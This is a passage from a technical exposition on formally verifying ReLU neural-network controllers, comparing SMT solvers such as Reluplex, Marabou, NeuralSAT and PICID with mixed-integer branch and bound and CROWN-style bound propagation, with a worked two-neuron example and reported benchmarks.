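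Suppose the solver now decides that neuron 2 is off. The arithmetic constraints again have no solution. The simplest clause to record, $\neg r_1 \lor r_2$ ("neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is on"), forbids the whole current path. But with neuron 2 off, the command is $1 - \text{ReLU}(x+1)$, which cannot exceed 1 whether neuron 1 is on or off, so the solver may instead learn the shorter clause $r_2$. Both neurons are then on. Because the command is now $-1$ and no decision is left to undo, the query is unsatisfiable.

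Shortening the clause gains nothing in this example, but it matters in a large network. A clause that mentions $k$ neurons removes a fraction $1/2^k$ of all on/off patterns, so a clause with three neurons removes an eighth of them, while one with forty removes about one in a trillion.

The order of decisions also affects the number of leaves. A search that started with neuron 2 would need only two. If neuron 2 is off, the command is at most 1. If it is on, then $x \ge 1$, which forces neuron 1 on and gives a command of $-1$.

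### Why general-purpose solvers failed

The search tree stays small because the solver deduces from $x \le -1$ that neuron 2 is off. If the arithmetic solver only checked the constraints it received, it would not make this deduction, because a disjunction adds no constraint until the SAT solver picks a side. With neuron 1 off and neuron 2 undecided, $a_2$ could then be 0.1 and the command could reach 1.1, so the search would have to decide neuron 2 as well and would visit all four patterns. In a network with hundreds of neurons, contradictions would appear only after many decisions, and each would rule out very little. General solvers do some of this deduction, called propagation, but they often use it sparingly because it takes time.

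Katz and colleagues measured the result in 2017. They took two of the ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries, each asking whether a certain output could reach a certain constant. All eight were satisfiable. Each solver had four hours per query:

| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |
| MathSAT | SMT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
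| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| Gurobi | MILP | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLU atoms | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. Exact fractions avoid rounding errors, but their numerators and denominators can become very long, and calculating with them is usually at least ten times slower than using floating point.

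The comparison is weaker evidence about Gurobi because its encoding used one very large constant $M$ for every neuron. Such a constant makes the relaxation nearly useless, as the bound of 50 for the worked controller shows. Gurobi's logs fit this explanation, since it finished quickly whenever it needed no case split and ran out of time whenever it did.

General SMT solvers still perform poorly on the ACAS Xu queries. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report that CVC5, the successor of CVC4, solved none of them within two hours.

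No specialised solver can escape the difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by building Boolean formulas out of ReLUs. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single neuron computes an "or". A network can add up many such clauses, and asking whether the sum can reach the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be a fast solver for every Boolean formula. The practical aim is to be fast on the networks that engineers train.

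### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", avoids most case splits by extending the simplex method.

Simplex stores the equations in a tableau, which expresses some of the variables, called basic, in terms of the others. With $y$ for the command, $z_i$ for the pre-activations and $a_i$ for the outputs of the neurons, a slightly simplified tableau for the worked controller is

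$$z_1 = x + 1, \qquad z_2 = x - 1, \qquad y = 1 - a_1 + a_2.$$

The basic variables are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $y$. The bounds are $-2 \le x \le 2$, $a_1 \ge 0$, $a_2 \ge 0$ and a lower bound on $y$ from the query. Every variable has a current value, and these values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds during the search.

Two operations change this state. An update gives a non-basic variable a new value and recalculates the basic ones. A pivot solves one equation for a different variable and substitutes the result into the others, so a basic and a non-basic variable trade places. Pivoting makes a variable non-basic so that an update can change its value, and it leaves the set of solutions unchanged. Simplex repeats these operations until all values are within their bounds, or until some basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable can change to bring it back. In the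 second case, no solution exists.

Reluplex adds the requirement $a_i = \max(0, z_i)$ for each neuron and lets the values violate this requirement as well. It first repairs the bounds. Then it picks a neuron that violates the requirement and either sets $a_i$ to $\max(0, z_i)$ or sets $z_i$ to $a_i$. If the variable it needs to change is basic, it pivots first. The change may push other variables out of bounds, so Reluplex then goes back to repairing the bounds.

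The search can be very quick for the satisfiable query with the threshold 0.9. Suppose it starts with $x$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ at 0, so that $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = -1$ and $y = 1$. All bounds hold, and only neuron 1 violates its ReLU constraint, because its pre-activation is 1 but its output is 0. Reluplex can pivot $z_1$ with $x$, which gives $x = z_1 - 1$, and set $z_1$ to 0. Now $x = -1$ and $z_2 = -2$, both neurons satisfy their ReLU constraints, and $y$ is still 1. The search has found the counterexample $x = -1$ without deciding whether any neuron was on or off.

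With the threshold at 1.1, no counterexample exists, and the repairs undo one another:

| Step | x | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | y below 1.1; neuron 1 |
| Pivot y with a₂, set y to 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | neurons 1 and 2 |
| Set a₁ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | neuron 2 |
| Pivot z₂ with x, set z₂ to 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | x above 2; neuron 1 |
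| Pivot x with z₂, set x to 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | neurons 1 and 2 |

Without splitting, the repairs could continue forever, so Reluplex counts the repairs of each neuron and splits on a neuron when its count reaches five, a number that Katz and colleagues found by trial. One branch sets the lower bound of $z_i$ to 0 (on), and the other sets the upper bound to 0 (off).

The limit on repairs also guarantees that the search ends. With known rules for choosing pivots, simplex takes finitely many steps to restore the bounds or show that they can't be restored. Between splits, the solver can repair each neuron only a fixed number of times. Each split fixes one neuron as on or off for the rest of its branch, and the network has finitely many neurons.

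### Tightening the bounds

Repairs alone would rarely prove anything about a large network. The proofs depend on bound tightening, which derives new bounds from the rows of the tableau regardless of the current values. After the first pivot in the table, one row is

$$a_2 = y - 1 + a_1.$$

Since $y \ge 1.1$ and $a_1 \ge 0$, we have $a_2 \ge 0.1$. A neuron with a positive output is on, so $z_2 = a_2 \ge 0.1$ and hence $x \ge 1.1$. Then $z_1 \ge 2.1$, so neuron 1 is also on and $a_1 \ge 2.1$. With this new bound on $a_1$, the row that gave $a_2 \ge 0.1$ now gives $a_2 \ge 2.2$. But $x \le 2$ implies $z_2 \le 1$, and therefore $a_2 \le 1$. These bounds on $a_2$ contradict each other, so the query is unsatisfiable, and the solver does not need to split on any neuron to prove it.

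The relaxation in the previous section could not prove this limit, because its neuron bounds came from the input region alone. The derivation above also works backwards from the query's condition on the output. Tightening alone settles few real queries, but Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons, tightening could fix all the others as on or off.

When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound after several nested splits, Reluplex identifies which splits caused the conflict. If the bounds already conflicted after the fifth of eight splits, the search undoes the last three together. It doesn't store the conflict as a clause, so it may reach the same conflict in another part of the tree.

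### The ACAS Xu experiment of 2017

Katz and colleagues then used Reluplex on their ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks. Times and splits in the table are totals over the networks with the given result:

| Property | Result | Networks | Hours | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | proved | 41 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
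| | timeout | 4 | | |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | proved | 1 | 0.1 | 88,388 |
| | violated | 35 | 22.9 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved | 42 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | proved | 42 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved | 1 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
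| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | proved | 1 | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout | 1 | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated | 1 | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved | 1 | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved | 1 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

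Of 171 queries, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and left 5 unresolved. The networks had 300 neurons, about ten times as many as the largest networks that earlier methods could verify. Reluplex split on at most 69 neurons in any one branch of the search, so it did not have to check most of the $2^{300}$ on/off patterns individually.

The running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. Reluplex took about eleven minutes per network to check Property 3, which covers a narrow cone of encounters, but did not finish Property 7, which covers almost every possible encounter.

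The violations of property 2 were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may advise a turn for a distant intruder if they advised one a moment earlier, and the developers accepted this behaviour. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault, because the network's advice in that encounter differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

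### Relaxations inside the search: Planet and Marabou

In the same year, Ehlers built a solver called Planet that stays closer to DPLL(T). A SAT solver chooses the states of the neurons. Before each decision, a linear-programming solver checks whether the query is still feasible when every undecided neuron satisfies the three triangle inequalities. Undecided neurons therefore constrain the problem from the start, unlike in the plain disjunctive encoding. After each decision, Planet uses fast interval calculations to find other neurons whose state is now forced.

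When the linear program is infeasible, Planet uses elastic filtering to look for a short clause. It gives each chosen neuron state a slack variable that allows the state to be violated, and minimises the total slack. It then makes the state with the largest slack strict, and repeats the process until the program is infeasible again. The strict states are then enough to make the program infeasible, so the clause mentions only them. In the worked query, with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, the minimum total slack is 0.1, all of it for neuron 2. Making neuron 2's state strict leaves no solution, so the method produces the short clause $r_2$.

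Ehlers compared the solvers on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on the original constraints. With Planet's triangle constraints added, both improved greatly, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. So much of Planet's advantage came from these constraints, not from its search. Clause learning helped less on harder queries. Planet took 107 seconds to prove that changing the inner pixels of one handwritten "3" by up to 8 per cent could not make a network read it as a "4". At 12 per cent, it ran for four hours without an answer, and the clauses it learned were long, so they pruned little of the search. Another weakness, according to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), is that Planet has no heuristic for deciding which neuron to split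 first.

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex and has since replaced most of its parts. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes three changes to the search, the simplest of which is to the tableau. When Marabou reads the query, it introduces the difference $c = a - z$ for each neuron, which is never negative. "On" is the bound $c \le 0$ and "off" is the bound $a \le 0$. A case split therefore changes one bound and adds no equation, so the solver need not rebuild the tableau. This change more than halved the running time of the simplex engine.

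The second change replaces Reluplex's repairs of one neuron at a time with a procedure called DeepSoI, which measures how much all neurons together violate their ReLU constraints and tries to reduce that total to zero within the relaxation. For a single ReLU, a natural measure is the gap $a - \max(0, z)$. In the worked query, the total gap cannot fall below 0.1, because $a_2$ has to exceed $a_1$ by that much. If the total reaches zero, the point found is a counterexample. If it stays positive, a counterexample may still exist, because the search is partly random and may have missed a better point. Marabou then splits on the neuron that it estimates affects the total most.

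Marabou runs bound propagation through the whole network at every node of the search tree and passes the tighter bounds to the simplex engine. Reluplex tightened bounds using only the rows of its tableau.

Wu and colleagues tested Marabou 2.0 against an early version of Marabou on 745 queries, with one processor core and an hour for each. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The test did not measure how much each change contributed, but none of the gain came from clause learning, which the developers were still adding.

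### Learning clauses: NeuralSAT and PICID

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) introduced NeuralSAT in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. It combines strong bounds with the full range of modern SAT-solving techniques. They argue that Reluplex and Planet lost the benefit of clause learning by moving the case splits from the SAT solver to the arithmetic solver. This criticism fits Reluplex better than Planet, whose SAT solver does learn clauses.

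NeuralSAT's theory solver uses linear programming to check the chosen states and bound propagation to limit the output. If the triangle relaxation supplies the bounds, the worked query goes as follows. With no decisions, the command is at most 1.25, so a counterexample remains possible. The solver decides that neuron 1 is off, finds that the command is then 1, learns the clause $r_1$ and returns to the start. Unit propagation now sets neuron 1 on. This shrinks the region to $[-1, 2]$ and the bounds of neuron 2 from $[-3, 1]$ to $[-2, 1]$, so the triangle's upper side becomes $a_2 \le (x+1)/3$. The command is at most

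$$-x + \frac{x+1}{3},$$

which is largest at $x = -1$, where it equals 1. That is below 1.1, and since no decision is left to undo, the query is unsatisfiable. One decision was enough, whereas the tree above also split on neuron 2.

NeuralSAT also restarts when the search seems stuck. It drops all decisions but keeps the learned clauses, so it can try the neurons in a different order without repeating known failures. On one hard set of problems, Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together raised the number verified by 53 per cent. This is better evidence for clause learning than NeuralSAT's clear lead over Marabou in the same study, because those two programs differ in many other ways.

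Shorter learned clauses are more useful, and elastic filtering shortens them but requires solving more linear programs. PICID, by Isac and colleagues, combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL and instead derives the clause from the proof of the contradiction. When linear constraints are infeasible, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the variables' bounds, and the simplex calculation yields the weights. PICID then checks which bounds the contradiction uses. If a bound comes from a decision, PICID adds that decision to the clause. If the solver derived the bound earlier, PICID examines the proof of that bound in the same way. Bounds given by the query add nothing to the clause.

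In the worked query, with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, a single equation suffices:

$$y + a_1 - a_2 = 1, \qquad \text{but} \qquad y \ge 1.1,\; a_1 \ge 0,\; a_2 \le 0.$$

The left side is at least 1.1. The bound on $y$ comes from the query, and $a_1 \ge 0$ holds because a ReLU's output is never negative, so the only decision involved is "neuron 2 off". The procedure learns $r_2$ without solving another linear program. The same weighted sum can be part of a certificate that a separate program checks.

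Isac and colleagues ran 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 90 minutes each. The Marabou in this comparison writes proofs in the same format as PICID:

| Solver | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 40 | 82 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 |
| PICID, 16 cores | 45 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 |

Across four sets of benchmarks, PICID without parallel processing was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on unsatisfiable queries that both solved. On satisfiable queries, it ranged from a third slower to 2.9 times as fast. This is expected because a clause helps exclude on/off patterns, while a counterexample needs only one pattern that works.

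NeuralSAT settled all 180 queries. Isac and colleagues attribute the difference to the symbolic bounding methods that PICID leaves out because detailed proofs for them are hard to produce. Clause learning thus speeds up a given solver considerably, but it does not make up for weaker bounds.

### Reusing conflicts from one query to the next

Engineers usually run several queries on one controller. They may shrink an input region until the property holds, or split a hard region into pieces. Solvers usually start each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) instead keep the clauses learned in earlier queries, which record combinations of neuron states that cannot produce a counterexample. For this reuse to be sound, they require that the new query concern the same network, that its input region lie inside the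 old one, and that every output it counts as a violation also counted as one in the old query. Any counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, so the combinations that the old query excluded stay excluded.

For the worked controller, the clause $r_1$ from the threshold 1.1 remains valid if the threshold rises to 1.2 or the region shrinks. It is not valid at 0.9, where $x = -2$ is a counterexample with neuron 1 off. On the region $[-2, -1.5]$ with threshold 0.9, every state is a counterexample with neuron 1 off, so a solver that reused the clause would wrongly report that no counterexample exists.

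The implementation adds a SAT solver to Marabou and loads it with the inherited clauses. At each node of the search tree, after bound propagation, the SAT solver checks the neurons' current on/off states against these clauses. It either closes the branch or derives the states of more neurons, which tightens the arithmetic constraints.

One test measured how far an image can change before a classifier's answer changes, by trying larger and smaller distances in turn. Clauses from a larger distance can be reused at a smaller one, but not the reverse. Reusing them cut the average time over 1,000 images from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number solved within the time limit from 160 to 185.

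The other test, which is closer to control, used queries from training a Lyapunov function, a mathematical certificate of good behaviour, for a neural controller that docks a spacecraft. When a query exceeded its time limit, the program halved the input region and passed the clauses on to both halves. For the 491 queries that needed splitting, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up. Another 189 queries were solved at the first attempt, so they had no earlier clauses to reuse.

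These gains came from few clauses, about eight per verification attempt in the spacecraft test. The clauses were longer than necessary because the program records every decision on the failed path, including those that did not contribute to the contradiction. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening them to future work.

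## How mixed-integer solvers search, and why neuron bounds matter

A MILP solver searches the same on/off patterns as an SMT solver, but it also computes an upper limit on the command within each part of the search. It can discard a part once this limit is low enough. Tighter limits shorten the search, and their tightness depends largely on the neuron bounds $l$ and $u$ in the encoding.

### Branch and bound

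To find the largest command of a controller, the solver keeps a list of open parts, which at first contains only the whole problem. It also keeps the incumbent, which is the largest command found so far. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take an open part, let its binaries have any value from 0 to 1, and solve the resulting linear program. The optimum is an upper limit on every command in that part.
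2. Discard the part if the linear program has no solution or if its optimum is no higher than the incumbent. If all binaries come out as 0 or 1, the solution is a true behaviour of the network, so it settles the part and may become the new incumbent.
3. Otherwise, choose a binary with a fractional value and replace the part with two smaller ones, fixing the binary at 0 in one and at 1 in the other.

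The highest limit among the open parts is an upper limit for the whole problem, and the gap is the distance between that limit and the incumbent. The search ends when the gap is zero or below a tolerance that the user sets.

For the two-neuron controller on $[-2, 2]$, the first relaxation reaches its maximum of 1.25 at $x = -1$, where $a_2 = 0.25$ and $d_2 = 0.25$. Running the network at this state gives a command of 1, so the incumbent is 1 and the gap is 0.25. The relaxation's maximum is above the amplifier's limit of 1.1, so the solver has to branch. Only $d_2$ needs a fractional value, so the solver branches on it. Fixing $d_2$ at 0 lowers the maximum to 1, and fixing it at 1 lowers the maximum to $-1$. Neither branch can beat the incumbent, so the largest command is 1, and the solver has proved the property by solving three linear programs.

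In a large network, hundreds of binary variables may be fractional, and the solver can easily pick a less useful one to branch on. Suppose it branches on neuron 1 here. With neuron 1 off, $x \le -1$ and the command is $1 + a_2$. Neuron 2's triangle still allows $a_2 = (x+2)/4$, so the limit is 1.25, at $x = -1$. With neuron 1 on, $x \ge -1$ and the command is $-x + a_2$, which again reaches 1.25 at $x = -1$, so neither part has a tighter limit than the original problem.

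Branching on neuron 1 fails because its relaxation was already exact. The output $a_1$ enters the command with weight $-1$, so maximising the command pushes $a_1$ down to its true value whatever $d_1$ is. But the branch does narrow the range of $x$, and the solver has not used this to update the bounds of neuron 2. Recomputing them makes the difference:

| Branch | Bounds of neuron 2 | Limit on the command |
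|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off, old bounds | [−3, 1] | 1.25 |
| Neuron 1 off, recomputed bounds | [−3, −2] | 1 |
| Neuron 1 on, old bounds | [−3, 1] | 1.25 |
| Neuron 1 on, recomputed bounds | [−2, 1] | 1 |

In the first branch, neuron 2 is stable and off. In the second, its triangle is smaller and has zero height at $x = -1$. Both limits are below 1.1, which proves the property.

The observation about neuron 1 holds more generally. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) write the ReLU as $(z + |z|)/2$ and check the sign of each absolute value's coefficient in the objective. In the last hidden layer, a neuron with a negative output weight needs no binary when the solver maximises, and one with a positive weight needs none when it minimises. Across both problems, this saves half of that layer's binaries. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no such saving is possible in earlier layers.

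### The worst case and its margin

An SMT solver that has proved the command never exceeds 1.1 has to run again if the engineer buys an amplifier that trips at 1.05. A mixed-integer solver finds the maximum command, which is 1, and this settles the question for every threshold. An interrupted search is also useful, because the maximum lies between the incumbent (the best value found so far) and the current upper bound. After the first relaxation, the worked controller's largest command is known to lie between 1 and 1.25, which is enough to show that it won't trip an amplifier with a threshold of 1.3.

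Some design questions require a numerical answer. For example, a robust MPC scheme tolerates only a bounded difference between the network's command and its own, so the engineer has to know the largest difference that can occur. The solver also returns the state where this difference occurs, which is where the network imitates the MPC least accurately.

Finding good incumbents early lets the solver discard more of the search space. General-purpose solvers do not use the fact that the constraints describe a continuous function with easily computed gradients, but Sherlock, a 2018 tool by Dutta and colleagues, does. It starts from a random state and climbs the gradient of the command. Within one on/off pattern the gradient is constant, so a linear program can directly find the best state for that pattern. When the climb stalls at a command $\hat u$, Sherlock uses the MILP solver to search for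 any state whose command is at least $\hat u + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance. If one exists, the climb resumes from there. Otherwise, $\hat u + \delta$ is an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most $\delta$.

The worked example takes one round with $\delta = 0.05$, the value in their experiments. At $x = 0$ the command is 0 and its gradient is $-1$, so the linear program moves to $x = -1$, where the command is 1. The MILP solver then finds that no state gives 1.05 or more, so the maximum lies between 1 and 1.05.

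Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with the MILP solver Gurobi alone on 16 networks. On a single core, Gurobi was faster on the smaller networks, but Sherlock was faster on all six with more than 1,000 neurons. For a network of 3,057 neurons, Sherlock took 1 hour 7 minutes and Gurobi took 15 hours. For the largest, with 6,845 neurons, Sherlock took three and a half minutes, while Gurobi ran out of time. Sherlock was quick on this network because its first climb found the true maximum and the first relaxation was tight enough to confirm it without branching. The number of neurons therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard a query is.

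### Cutting planes

Instead of branching, a solver can add a constraint that removes the fractional solution but keeps every true behaviour of the network. Such a constraint is a cutting plane, or cut. In the worked example, the relaxation reaches 1.25 with $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 0.25$. The inequality

$$a_2 \le a_1$$

excludes this point. It is valid because $a_2 = 0$ when neuron 2 is off, and $a_2 = x - 1 < x + 1 \le a_1$ when neuron 2 is on. The command is $1 - (a_1 - a_2)$, so the cut limits it to 1 and the solver does not need to branch at all.

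This cut succeeds where tighter formulations of single neurons could not because it links two neurons. MILP solvers derive cuts by methods that apply to any mixed-integer linear program, such as Gomory cuts and mixed-integer rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) that these methods still produce strong cuts for neural networks, including some that relate neurons in several layers. On some queries that specialised verifiers could not solve, a general solver finished quickly because its cuts left little or no branching to do.

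### Computing neuron bounds

Beyond the first layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact, the methods differ in how much they take into account about the layers before.

Interval arithmetic passes a range for each neuron from layer to layer. If the outputs of one layer lie within $r$ of their midpoints $\mu$, the next pre-activations satisfy

$$W\mu + b - |W|\,r \;\le\; z \;\le\; W\mu + b + |W|\,r,$$

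where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer. It treats the neurons of a layer as if they could vary independently, so the bounds become exponentially looser with depth.

Bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. The standard method, CROWN, starts at the neuron of interest and works backwards. Where it needs an upper bound on an unstable ReLU, it replaces the ReLU with the sloping upper side of the triangle. Where it needs a lower bound, it uses $a \ge \alpha z$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$. It then substitutes the formula for $z$ in terms of the previous layer, and repeats these steps until only the input remains. The result is a linear function of the input, and its maximum over a box is easy to find. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*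 that one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

For the worked command $1 - a_1 + a_2$, an upper bound needs a lower line for $a_1$ and an upper line for $a_2$:

$$u(x) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha(x+1) + \frac{x+2}{4} \;=\; 1.5 - \alpha + \left(\tfrac14 - \alpha\right)x.$$

Over $[-2, 2]$, a slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of 2, no better than interval arithmetic. But every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the verifier can search for the best one. At $\alpha = 1/4$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 1.25. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes a fast gradient-based search that tightens the bounds, a method now known as α-CROWN. When the search converges fully, the result equals that of a linear program over the triangle relaxation, as in this example.

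Linear programming can also compute neuron bounds. The solver maximises and then minimises each neuron's pre-activation over the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers, which takes two linear programs per neuron. Solving two MILPs per neuron instead gives exact bounds, but for neurons in the last layers each MILP can be nearly as hard as the original query. A faster variant includes only one layer in each program and uses the bounds already found for that layer's inputs.

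To see what the extra effort can buy, suppose a deeper network feeds the worked command into a further neuron with pre-activation $u(x) - 1.1$:

| Method | Upper bound on u(x) | Upper bound on the pre-activation | State of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 0.9 | unstable |
| Bound propagation, slope 0 or 1 | 2 | 0.9 | unstable |
| Bound propagation, best slope | 1.25 | 0.15 | unstable |
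| Linear program | 1.25 | 0.15 | unstable |
| MILP | 1 | −0.1 | stable, off |

Only the exact bound removes this neuron's binary variable. The other bounds still differ in usefulness, because an upper bound of 0.15 gives a much flatter triangle relaxation than one of 0.9.

If quickly computed bounds prove a neuron stable, it doesn't need tighter ones. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, therefore starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs, and then MILPs, only for neurons that remain unstable. Xu and colleagues credit this preprocessing with reducing the search space by at least an order of magnitude. Their own verifier, LayerABS, treats each layer in turn as the output. The saving of half the binaries, which otherwise applies only to the last hidden layer, then helps in each of these smaller problems. Xu and colleagues report verification times up to 58 per cent shorter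 than MIPVerify's.

### What tight bounds are worth for a controller

Sosnin and Tsay measured the effect on networks that imitate an MPC law for a plant with four state variables and two commands. They trained 100 networks with six layers of ten neurons and 100 with one layer of 60. For each network, they computed neuron bounds by every method and passed each resulting program to Gurobi, with up to 32 threads and a limit of one hour.

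In one test, the solver had to find how far the state could move in a randomly chosen direction after four control steps. The program contains a copy of the controller for every step, joined by the plant's equations, so it behaves like a very deep network. The results for the six-layer controllers were:

| Source of the bounds | Excess of the relaxed optimum | Time for bounds (s) | Time to solve (s) | Solved, of 100 |
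|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 | 933 | 73 |
| Programs of one layer each | 66,960% | 1.7 | 809 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 5,016% | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, partitioned with four groups | 3,134% | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| MILPs | 40% | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

The average solving times include only the networks that every method solved, so they understate the advantage of tight bounds. Even so, exact bounds shortened the final search from over sixteen minutes to six seconds. Computing them took nearly nineteen minutes, which is too long to be worthwhile for a single direction. But the same bounds can be reused for every direction, and a polytope around the reachable states requires several. On these averages, exact bounds give the lowest total time for four or more directions.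 If a box around the states is enough, no further search is needed, because the exact bounds on the final state variables already form the smallest such box.

α-CROWN did worse than the linear programs it approximates, and took seven times as long. Sosnin and Tsay stopped its search for slopes after 20 steps, which is too few for such a deep problem, and networks this small gain almost nothing from a GPU. For a small controller, ordinary linear programs may therefore be the better choice.

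The single-layer networks were easier. Gurobi solved all 100 whichever bounds it used, taking 63 seconds on average with interval bounds and 8 seconds with exact bounds.

In the other test, the solver had to find the largest deviation from the MPC command. For the six-layer networks, exact bounds took only 5.5 seconds to compute, reduced the average solving time from 1,238 to 885 seconds, and raised the number of problems solved from 67 to 73. The gain is smaller because much of the difficulty comes from the encoding of the MPC law, which neuron bounds do not affect. Tighter bounds did not always help. With α-CROWN's bounds, Gurobi solved only 63 of these problems, fewer than with intervals. Changing the bounds also changes the solver's later choices, and some of those choices slow the search.

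### Bound propagation in place of the linear program

Branch and bound only needs a valid limit for each part, which need not come from a linear program. Linear-programming solvers give tight limits but are hard to run in parallel on a GPU. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses bound propagation instead. According to Li and colleagues, on control problems it usually looks for a counterexample first by following gradients, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and branches only if both fail. When it branches, a GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

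The obstacle is that a branch adds a condition on a neuron, while plain bound propagation only uses the input box. With neuron 1 of the worked controller off, the command is at most $1 + (x+2)/4$. Over the whole interval $[-2, 2]$ this gives 2, because the calculation ignores the condition $x + 1 \le 0$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with Lagrange multipliers. In this part of the search, $-(x+1)$ is never negative, so adding any multiple $\beta \ge 0$ of it leaves a valid upper bound:

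$$u(x) \;\le\; 1 + \frac{x+2}{4} - \beta(x+1).$$

At $\beta = 0$ the bound is 2. At $\beta = 1/4$ it is 1.25, the same as the linear program gives with the old neuron bounds. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron bounds, the best slopes $\alpha$ and multipliers $\beta$ reproduce the optimum of the linear program exactly. The verifier searches for them with a few steps of gradient ascent. It can stop at any time, since all permitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give a sound bound.

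Multipliers can also tighten the neuron bounds themselves. In the same branch, the pre-activation of neuron 2 satisfies

$$x - 1 \;\le\; x - 1 - \beta'(x+1),$$

and $\beta' = 1$ gives an upper bound of $-2$. Neuron 2 is therefore off and the command is at most 1, as in the table of branches above. By adjusting neuron bounds and output bounds together, the method can beat a linear program that keeps its neuron bounds fixed.

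The multipliers are also necessary for completeness. Consider the impossible pattern with neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on. The command is then $x$, and plain bound propagation reports a limit of 2. No neuron is left to split, so the verifier is stuck with a part that contains no states at all. With multiplier $t + 1$ for the condition $x \le -1$ and $t$ for the condition $x \ge 1$, the bound becomes

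$$x - (t+1)(x+1) + t(x-1) \;=\; -1 - 2t.$$

It falls without limit as $t$ grows, which shows that the part is empty. Before β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation had to call a linear-programming solver to recognise empty parts.

### Cuts on the GPU

Bound propagation handles each part with little computation, but it does not tighten the triangle relaxation, so the number of parts can become enormous. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to accept arbitrary cuts, including those that contain the binaries $d$. Each cut gets its own multiplier, as each split does. Their verifier, GCP-CROWN, runs the MILP solver CPLEX on the CPU with branching switched off, so it only produces cuts. Meanwhile, the GPU branches and adds new cuts as they arrive, so a slow MILP solver does not delay the search.

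The benefit was large on a standard set of image-classification queries. For the first of its three networks, with 100 queries and a limit of one hour each, the averages were:

| Method | Source of the limits | Time (s) | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear programs on a CPU | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | bound propagation on a GPU | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |
| Gurobi with α-CROWN's neuron bounds | linear programs and cuts on a CPU | 336 | 8,523 | 3% |
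| GCP-CROWN | bound propagation and cuts | 4.1 | 2,581 | 0% |

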